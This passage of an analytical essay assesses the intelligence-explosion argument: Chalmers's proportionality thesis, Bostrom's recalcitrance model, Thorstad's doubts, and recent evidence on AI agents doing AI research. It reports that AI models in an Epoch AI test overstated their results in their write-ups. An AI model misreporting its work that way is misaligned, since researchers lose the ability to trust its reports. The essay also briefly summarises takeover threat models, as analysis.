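The machines never get more than about 21 percent above the starting level, and almost half of that improvement comes from the first step.

Gains can also shrink without intelligence levelling off. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that a quantity still grows without limit if the *n*th step adds only 1/*n*. Intelligence also eventually passes any given level if the *n*th step raises it by 10/*n* percent (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on).

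| Generations | Steady 10 percent | Gain halves each time | Gain of 10/*n* percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

In the last column, however, a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or nearly two trillion years at one generation per second. The proportionality thesis can therefore be false even if intelligence has no upper limit, and the lack of a limit does little to support a forecast of superintelligence within decades.

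In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) called the argument unsound because a series of exponentially shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every increase to be at least δ. This does rule out a converging series, but it doesn't guarantee that the next machine will exist, so McDermott's doubt still counts against the second line of the argument, as Chalmers acknowledged.

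### Which scale of intelligence?

A 10 percent gain in intelligence is meaningful only on a numerical scale. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. If the most intelligent human scores 100 and each generation of machines scores 10 percent more than the last, the machines pass superintelligence, defined as 100 times the human score, in 49 generations. If every score is replaced with its base-10 logarithm, the human scores 2 and superintelligence is 200, which corresponds to 10²⁰⁰ on the original scale. The same machines then need 4,784 generations to reach it. Their gains are also no longer proportional, because each generation adds about 0.04 to the score, a shrinking share of the total.

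Rescaling changes which machine counts as 100 times as intelligent as a person, and whether the improvement from one generation to the next stays above δ, but not what any machine can do. Even the comparison with a mouse, which Chalmers used to define AI++, is ambiguous in this way. If a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 100, a machine "as far above" that human might score 199 or 10,000, depending on whether distance means a difference or a ratio. With steady gains of 10 percent per generation, machines would reach 199 after 8 generations and 10,000 after 49.

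Chalmers's remedy was to consider only measures that match intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough for people to recognise the result as superintelligence. Ord's discussion of chess suggests that intuition may settle little. Researchers rate chess programs by Elo score, the logarithm of a more basic measure on which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially on the basic measure, and neither description is clearly the right one. Ord doubted that there is always a fact about which measure is more natural. If there is none for general intelligence, the proportionality thesis is not a definite claim until someone chooses a scale.

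Ord called two measures similar if growth without bound on either implies growth without bound on the other. A score and its logarithm are similar, so choosing between them cannot affect whether intelligence grows without bound. But AI++ is a finite level. A series of machines might reach it even if their intelligence has an upper limit, and growth without bound might still take far too long to reach it.

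The proportionality thesis is harder to defend if the measure of intelligence has a maximum. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each agent gets a score between 0 and 1, based on its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, though real systems might come ever closer to it. On this scale, nothing can be 100 times as intelligent as a person unless people score 0.01 or less. If people score 0.5, gains of 10 percent per generation would exceed the maximum at the eighth generation, so the proportionality thesis has to fail before then.

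Hutter also showed how a change of scale can produce a singularity. Suppose a chess program's intelligence score *I* equals the time *t*, and a score of 1 means perfect play. The score rises steadily to 1, without an explosion. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − *I*), however, the same program's intelligence goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 higher is only slightly more intelligent. But he allowed that a tiny advantage among nearly perfect agents might decide which of them survives, as split seconds decide a race.

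Ord gave a similar example from engineering, where the average time between a system's failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent. He pointed out that a widely used measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks a system can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite score would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kind of task tested.

Most of Dennett's (2012) reply, *The mystery of David Chalmers*, was about consciousness, but he also objected to human-centred measures of intelligence. Chalmers defended such measures and added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred one. He was right that Dennett had given no reason to reject any particular premise. But the proportionality thesis needs a measure that increases in step with the ability to design AI, and the abilities that people value most may not be the ones that make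 a good designer.

### The argument without intelligence

Chalmers had already separated the two roles in the target article, where he gave a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. One capacity, G, amplifies itself, because systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Another capacity, H, is something people care about that increases with G. In the original argument, intelligence filled both roles. Chalmers assigned every cognitive system a positive number for each capacity and defined the relations between the capacities as follows.

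- **Strict tracking:** G strictly tracks H in a class of systems if, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*, H(*a*)/H(*b*) is at least G(*a*)/G(*b*). If G doubles, H at least doubles.
- **Loose tracking:** G loosely tracks H if for every level *y* of H there is a level *x* of G such that every system in the class with more G than *x* has more H than *y*. There must also be such systems, so that the condition is not empty.
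- **Self-amplification:** Let G′ be the highest value of G that a system can give to something it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if our G′ is greater than our G and if G strictly tracks G′ in all the systems descended from us through a chain of creators with ever more G.

Programming ability was Chalmers's main candidate for G. Suppose people score 100 on it and can write a program that scores 110, so δ is 1.1. By strict tracking, a program with 1.1 times as much G as people has at least 1.1 times as much G′, so it can create a program that scores at least 121. That program can create one that scores at least 133.1, and after *n* generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. If there are no defeaters, G eventually exceeds any given level, and so does H, because G loosely tracks H.

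Loose tracking is a much weaker condition than strict tracking and can make the process far longer. Chalmers imagined that a hundredfold increase in H might require a thousandfold increase in G, which takes 73 generations if G grows by 10 percent per generation. If H instead starts at 1 and rises by only 1 each time G increases tenfold, G still loosely tracks H, but H takes 2,392 generations to reach 100. Chalmers's informal description of loose tracking requires only that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. A capacity that approached a ceiling in ever smaller steps would fit that description without exploding, but it would not meet his formal definition, which requires H to pass every level.

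He thought it reasonable to suppose that people could create programs that were better at programming than they were, that those programs could do the same in turn, and that various reasoning abilities would improve along with programming. Ord listed AI systems that, by 2026, had found better algorithms for training neural networks, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. But he noted that much recent progress had relied on training with rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, performance might level off. So programming may be one of the easiest abilities to amplify, and success at it is weak evidence about abilities with no clear test of success.

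Programming ability might explode without a matching increase in the ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers called this sort of problem a correlation obstacle. He used happiness as a hard case, since a better designer is not obviously happier. The ability to create happy systems might still increase along with design ability. Happiness could then explode, either in the main series of machines or in offshoots from it, but only if the designers chose to create happy systems.

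At a discussion described in *The Singularity, Again*, Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Chalmers's version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence partly answers this objection, because a single self-amplifying trick would be enough to start the process. How many other tricks would improve with it is an empirical question that Chalmers considered open, but he expected enough capacities to be correlated for any explosion to be interesting.

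### Limits, peaks and diminishing returns

The proportionality thesis might also fail because nothing much better can be built. Chalmers thought this as unlikely as he had when discussing premise 2, and McDermott himself said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Hutter was less certain. He extrapolated from worms to dogs to humans and expected much more intelligent machines to be possible, but he could not rule out that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals. He was also unsure whether the available improvement would be large enough to count as an "intelligence explosion".

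Even if intelligence above the human level is possible, premise 3 is false if something stops the machines before they reach AI++. Ord distinguished the limits of intelligence itself from several lower limits. An optimal neural network might be far below the most intelligent system that the same computing power could support, and an optimal silicon chip might be far below the physical limits of computing. Training data might lack information about some fields, especially what people do not put into words. An explosion could therefore end at different levels depending on how it began. Premise 3 is true only if each of these lower limits is above AI++ or the machines can find a way round it.

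Designers might also get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes a system worse even though better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers replied that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible paths upward from any point. He added that designers can see a promising region some distance away and go straight to it, which he called "hill-leaping". This is an advantage over evolution, which has to proceed through organisms that survive at every stage. But designers can leap only to regions they have some reason to think promising, and finding such regions may get harder.

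Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he argued that a 10 percent increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next increase much larger than 10 percent. He compared Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

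The comparison supports the thesis less than it seems to. It shows that a small difference in ability can greatly affect how useful a person's inventions are, but the thesis is about how intelligent the inventions are, and Turing's computers were not more intelligent than Turing. He also built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, so not all of the difference in results is due to his own ability. And a comparison between two humans cannot show whether returns diminish far above the human level. It does show that output need not increase smoothly with ability, which is also a reason to doubt a forecast of steadily shrinking gains.

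### Speed in place of intelligence

Chalmers argued that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his reply to the symposium, he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thought such a being would be as far above us as a human is above a dog, if not a mouse.

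But such a being need not be more intelligent than a human, because speed alone does not count under his criteria. The example better supports caring less about the definition, since a society facing such a being would have most of the same problems whether or not it qualified as AI++.

Hutter argued that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. If an agent and its environment both speed up by the same factor, their interaction does not change, and an agent without an outside clock would notice nothing. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and so make better decisions, but from its own point of view it receives information more slowly. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to consider it. There may be a limit to how much either kind of speedup can help, because an agent can usefully process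 only so much information and can learn only so much from a fixed amount of it.

Software makes the distinction even harder. Many AI programs give better answers when they have more computing time, so faster hardware makes their decisions more intelligent even though the program has not changed. But if two programs always produce the same outputs and one is faster, it is unclear whether the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggested distinguishing improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms and stipulating which count as increases in intelligence.

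Hutter also asked whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. People inside a simulated society that sped up uniformly would feel no change. Outsiders would soon be unable to follow events there and might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice. He wrote that an explosion would probably affect the outside world, and that new algorithms would bring qualitative changes that insiders could detect even if everything was also speeding up.

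### Two objections from the theory of computation

McDermott doubted that any method is extendible without limit. In Awret's account, he thought hardware might not be reliably extendible because breakthroughs in its design are discontinuous and unpredictable, and he raised similar doubts about direct programming and artificial evolution. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, also argued mathematically that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

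P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, checking a timetable for clashes is easy, but finding one without clashes may take a very long search. Some problems in NP are called NP-complete because a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP. McDermott's formal version of extendibility required the program produced at each step to solve, within the kind of time limit that defines P, every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size increasing from step to step. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, so no method can keep meeting this requirement as the size increases.

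Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute answered McDermott in their chapter for the Springer volume. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but argued that an intelligence explosion only requires programs that improve themselves until they vastly outperform humans, not programs that solve every problem in such a class. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott accepted this answer. It seems to show decisively that the theorem is irrelevant, since human engineers design useful machines without being able to solve every large NP-complete problem quickly. But it does not resolve McDermott's informal doubt about whether known methods can be extended far enough.

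Chalmers replied that premise 3 does not rely on extendible methods. He expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better methods, rather than a single method to lead all the way from AI to AI++. This is a fair correction of McDermott, but it again relies on the proportionality thesis. The new methods must each be good enough to produce the next significant increase, and McDermott doubted that they would be.

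In his symposium reply, Bringsjord based his objection on the theory of what machines can compute. This argument was more technical than the one in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord 2011), where he and Alexander Bringsjord accused believers in the singularity of relying on faith. An ordinary computer belongs to a class of machines equivalent in power to a Turing machine. No machine in this class can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians can describe a more powerful class of machines that could. Bringsjord argued that machines in the ordinary class can never create one in the more powerful class, and that a series starting with ordinary AI can therefore never reach AI++.

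Chalmers pointed out that intelligence does not depend on the class of computation in this way. If humans are in the ordinary class with mice and apes, that class contains the whole range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top. Chalmers also denied that the theory rules out the creation of a more powerful machine. It restricts what a computer can produce from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, a computer that controls physical equipment might be able to build a device that uses them. The first reply is enough to defeat the objection, because premise 3 concerns intelligence as people ordinarily understand it, and a superintelligence in that sense need not solve problems that no computer can.

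### Other routes, and a parody

Two contributors defended the singularity on other grounds. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that his Gödel machine was well on the way to self-improving intelligence. In *The New AI*, he had described how the machine works on its task while another part of its software searches for proofs. It starts with a formal description of its hardware and software, the known facts about its environment, and the reward it should maximise. When it proves that a rewrite of its software would increase the expected reward, it makes the rewrite, which may change any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

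In the target article, Chalmers cited Gödel machines as a theoretical example of systems that might improve themselves from a starting point far below human intelligence. In principle, a series that began there could pass through AI and AI+ to AI++. But he noted that implementation lagged far behind theory, and he wanted evidence that a suitable Gödel machine could be built within a century. The argument also still needs the proportionality thesis, because a Gödel machine's proof guarantees only that a change is worth making. It does not guarantee that large improvements remain or that the machine can find proofs of them in a reasonable time.

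Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. He claimed that if the universe expanded forever, its black holes would evaporate, which would violate quantum mechanics, so the universe must eventually collapse. The collapse would break the second law of thermodynamics unless something guided it through an infinite series of contractions. Tipler held that only intelligence could do this, and that carbon-based life could not survive the conditions. Chalmers thought that most physicists would question several of these claims. He added that even if they were true, the argument would not establish superintelligence, because Tipler had not shown that machines at or below human level could not guide the collapse.

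One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from outside the symposium, when a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion observed that Good's reasoning might apply equally well to teaching. Chalmers wrote the argument out, defining a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

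The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggested two places where it might fail. Nobody knows how to train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better than another may not be able to make pupils 10 percent better at teaching. Human brains also have limited capacity, which would probably bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI designers can change the machine itself, whereas teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have. This important difference removes one reason to expect diminishing returns, but it does not show that returns to AI design are proportionate. The parody shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough to establish this.

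In his reply, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on these topics. According to Awret, Aleksander did touch on the subject, arguing that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. The philosopher David Thorstad later challenged the proportionality thesis directly, using evidence about returns to research.

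Whether greater-than-human AI would lead to superintelligence was still an open question in late 2026. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, warns that a few generations of systems getting better at improving AI would not show that the gains will keep compounding. Economists model a closely related problem. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, AI progress has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

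## Whether self-improvement would keep accelerating

The proportionality thesis is a claim about growth, so the history of populations, economies and technologies offers some evidence about it. In the symposium, Hanson used that history to argue that Chalmers could have reached his conclusion without the premises he used. Bostrom later modeled when growth in intelligence would accelerate, and Thorstad has argued that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers gave good reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

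### Growth without self-improving machines

Hanson began with how long humanity has taken to double its population or output. Foragers grew from ten thousand people to ten million in about a million years, which is ten doublings of a hundred thousand years each. Farmers doubled about every thousand years, and over the past century the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Growth was thus about 100 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and nearly 70 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another era brought a similar jump, the economy would double every few months or less. Hanson compared the number of doublings in each era and concluded that such an era, if it is coming, should begin within a century or so.

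He treated this growth as growth in intelligence because many of the capacities that have increased are mental, such as calculating, inferring and communicating. He also thought a whole civilisation's capacity mattered more than an isolated individual's. He wrote that, for many mental tasks, people are already as far beyond their ancestors of 100,000 years ago as those ancestors were beyond a mouse.

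Chalmers's reply about rising IQ scores answers only part of this, because it leaves out economic growth. He granted that economic and cultural development is perhaps more powerful, but saw little reason to think it could produce an increase as large as the one from mouse to human within centuries. By Hanson's account, the last such increase took 100,000 years, and Chalmers said Hanson gave no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

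Hanson based his argument for another jump in the growth rate on the two earlier ones, but two cases are weak grounds for predicting a third. Even without another jump, world output would grow about a millionfold in 300 years if it doubled every fifteen years. Whether that would amount to superintelligence depends on whether one measures a civilisation's total output or, as Chalmers did, the abilities of a single system.

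Steady growth of this kind is exponential: the quantity rises by the same percentage every year. The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published online in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage keeps rising. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the quantity goes to infinity by a definite date, as with the processors in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

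### Bostrom's model

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to state what would make growth exponential, hyperbolic or slower than either. His model has a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to make the system one unit more intelligent.

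Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, and its effort always equals its intelligence, which starts at 1. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so intelligence begins to rise at 0.1 a month. How intelligence grows after that depends only on how recalcitrance changes as the machine becomes more intelligent.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Intelligence after 5 months | After 9 months | Time to reach 100 |
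|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 1.50 | 1.90 | 82.5 years |
| Stays the same | 1.65 | 2.46 | 46 months |
| Falls in inverse proportion | 2.00 | 10.00 | 9.9 months |

Of three hypothetical machines, one improves by the same amount every month, another grows exponentially, and the third grows hyperbolically and would reach infinity in the tenth month. Yet after one month all three are within about 1 percent of one another. Unless the measurements are very precise, a short record of growth is not enough to tell which path a machine is on.

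Bostrom used the last assumption, that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. In Bostrom's example, as Thorstad reports it, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the machine is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18. These figures follow if human effort alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, starting with as much as the humans supply. Total effort is then twice the human contribution at the start, three times when intelligence has doubled, and 1,001 times when it has grown a thousandfold. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the takeoff would be either fast, which he defined as lasting minutes, hours or days, or moderate, which he defined as lasting months or years.

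In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows exponentially if the effort put into improving it rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, stays constant. Chalmers's thesis roughly corresponds to this case. Bostrom made the stronger assumption that improvement also gets easier as machines improve.

### Thorstad's grounds for doubt

Most sceptics in the symposium had questioned the concept of general intelligence or denied that machines would reach the human level. Thorstad granted the concept and human-level machines for the sake of argument and attacked only the assumptions about growth. He followed the editors of the Springer volume in dividing a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version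 he rejected, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and growth continues until those agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future.

The growth must therefore last a long time, and a period of acceleration is poor evidence that it will. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over eight billion in 2026, and Thorstad cited projections that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Hanson's history of growth relies partly on the same population record, so it includes a case in which acceleration ended. But population growth slowed largely because richer people had fewer children, and nothing similar would necessarily stop the owners of AI systems from running more of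 them.

Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He considered sustained hyperbolic growth implausible before looking at any particular argument for it, so a few suggestive considerations could not make it credible. This argument shows how much defenders have to prove, but it is less persuasive to someone who already thought such growth more likely. Hanson would regard large jumps in growth rates as rare but familiar, although the earlier ones took thousands of years.

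He then argued that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing without throwing anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

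Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on labour and equipment. Thorstad accepted that machines would cope better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge, which is one cause of the decline. But he held that the main cause lies in the problems themselves, because any sensible researcher, human or artificial, would make the easy discoveries first and be left with the harder ones.

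Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories, equipment and power, and Thorstad thought it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against a takeoff that needs new hardware and lasts only hours. It is weaker against Chalmers's timescale of "within decades", because AI research running ten times as fast would make a century of progress at the present rate in ten years.

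Thorstad also pointed to physical constraints. Adding transistors to a chip increases the energy that passes through it, which can overheat it. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects increasingly interfere. Chalmers argued that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, but this does not fully answer the objection, because resource shortages and engineering difficulties can slow growth long before a system reaches those limits. However, Thorstad's example concerns one way of improving hardware, and better algorithms could make machines more capable on the same chips.

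Finally, Thorstad argued that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In 2022, Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each, computing power had increased exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad added that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He thought anyone who believed this should explain what they meant by "intelligence", and why we should expect a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human to have godlike powers.

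Chess is a poor example for this purpose because, as Ord observed, a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise on the underlying measure of playing strength. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance has grown exponentially, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is now a candidate. Whether task length measures intelligence is disputable, but the question that matters for the proportionality thesis is whether it rises in step with the ability to improve AI.

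### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad noticed that Chalmers had offered little support for his most important assumption, that gains would be proportionate. The direct support is mainly a comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad called this the observational argument and objected that it relies on a single point on the curve. Sceptics can accept that design ability once rose faster than intelligence and still deny that it will do so through a long series of improvements. That point also favours Chalmers because it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run short of resources.

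He also accused Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, yet they didn't design computers. Chalmers could drop intelligence from the argument and refer only to design ability, as in his version with the capacities G and H. But then the Turing example would have to show that a small advantage in design ability produced machines with much more of it. It is unclear whether Turing's machines had any design ability, and his own advantage over an average person was arguably not small.

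Thorstad is right that the example cannot support the thesis. His criticism does not invalidate Chalmers's conditional argument that an explosion follows if design ability is proportionate, but it does make it hard to justify much confidence that superintelligence will arrive within any particular period.

Bostrom gave more reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad identified five. Three describe improvements that Thorstad considered plausible but too limited. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation or copy other people's brains, they could give a machine more to read, such as the Library of Congress, or they could run it on better hardware. Thorstad noted that Bostrom expected improvements to emulations to reach diminishing returns soon, and that humanity already has the Library of Congress without being superintelligent. The comparison with humanity is rather unfair,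 since no person has read more than a tiny part of the library.

Bostrom's other two reasons are that a single clever insight in software might produce superintelligence, and that machines might eventually reason generally enough to work on improving themselves. Thorstad replied that these only restate the hypothesis, because Bostrom gave no evidence that either was likely. The second scenario looks better supported than it did in 2014, now that developers use general-purpose models for AI research, but this doesn't show that rapid gains would follow.

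Bostrom appealed to history to support the claim that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Constant effort would then always produce the same percentage gain, which means that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Thorstad answered that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence, and that effort had risen eighteenfold rather than staying constant. He concluded that recalcitrance had increased, and that in Bostrom's own model this would not produce even exponential growth.

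If Thorstad is right, his conclusion affects the risk from superintelligence as well as its date. Bostrom's argument that AI might destroy humanity relies on a takeoff so fast that a single project gains power over everyone else. With slower growth, rivals would have time to catch up and governments to respond. Thorstad acknowledged that other arguments for catastrophe do not depend on an explosion, but he thought their defenders needed to do more to show that less powerful machines could take control.

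### How fast returns diminish

The eighteenfold increase in research effort is weaker evidence against an explosion than it appears. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, and each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the last. If each doubling had made the researchers 20 percent more productive, the doublings would have come faster and faster, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

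Moreover, recalcitrance fell when measured as effort per added transistor. The last doubling took about eighteen times as much effort as the first but added more than a million times as many transistors. Recalcitrance rose only if each doubling of hardware adds a roughly fixed amount of intelligence. Thorstad's objection to Bostrom therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Diminishing research productivity is not enough to support the objection by itself, and Thorstad noted that several defenders of an intelligence explosion already include it in their models.

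Economists and forecasters express the same question as a ratio, usually called *r*. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave a common way to estimate it:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms have the same effect as adding researchers. If *r* is above 1, a 10 percent increase in research input raises efficiency by more than 10 percent, which then supplies a still larger increase in input. If *r* is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before. In Davidson's illustrative curves, growth rises steeply within five to eight months when *r* is high enough and otherwise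 dies down.

The ratio is useful because it turns Thorstad's general claim about diminishing returns into a number that could fall above or below a threshold. It is difficult to estimate because some algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, and companies have been running larger ones every year. Gains attributed to researchers may therefore have come partly from the extra computing power, which would not be available if the stock of chips were fixed.

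Davidson gave an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have improved by a factor of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the true gain is a factor of 2.5. In this example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter. It would change the prediction about acceleration only if the original estimate of *r* lay between 1 and about 1.3.

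Davidson expected the real effect to be small, because he guessed that companies measure their progress every few months, before computing power has increased much. He asked them to publish the data needed to check this. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell with any confidence whether *r* exceeds 1. Even with a reliable present value, they would not know how *r* changes after many rounds of improvement.

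### How much AI research machines can do

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to the earliest steps in Chalmers's chain, because it comes from AI systems at roughly human level that work alongside people. It can show whether more capable systems contribute more to designing their successors. It does not cover later generations, in which machines far above human level would do the designing, and it does not settle which scale of intelligence to use.

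OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, succeed at research work inside the company. In October, agents working without help completed 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

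This is evidence that design ability has grown quickly along with general capability, though nobody can say whether the two grew in proportion without an agreed measure of intelligence. The uneven success rates fit Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If all research consisted of equally long tasks, and agents finished 46 percent of them instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. At 79 percent it would go 4.8 times as fast, and at 25 percent 1.3 times. Time spent checking failed attempts would reduce all three figures. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rates may not represent research as a whole.

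Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Four months is a short period, but his comparison is a good reason not to treat exponential growth on a benchmark as exponential growth in the ability to do research.

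Completing assigned tasks is also different from coming up with the idea that makes a better system possible. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested this second ability. The group took a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked AI models that had never seen the paper to invent a method that improved training as much. The models could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best result achieved 15 percent of the gain from the human method, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

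Epoch AI's test comes closest of all this evidence to measuring the ability that the proportionality thesis is about, because a machine that designs its successor must find improvements nobody has shown it. The test gives no sign that the models could yet replace the researchers who produce such improvements. However, it used only one technique, and a published success is a demanding standard, since most human attempts at a new method also fail. It measures the models' current ability, not how quickly they are improving, so the result is compatible with a proportionate increase that has only just begun.

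### Whether AI progress has sped up

AI progress has accelerated, as we would expect if AI systems were already contributing much to their own improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose 90 percent faster from April 2024 than before. But AI systems of that period were not good enough at research for their own work to be a likely explanation. The acceleration also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step.

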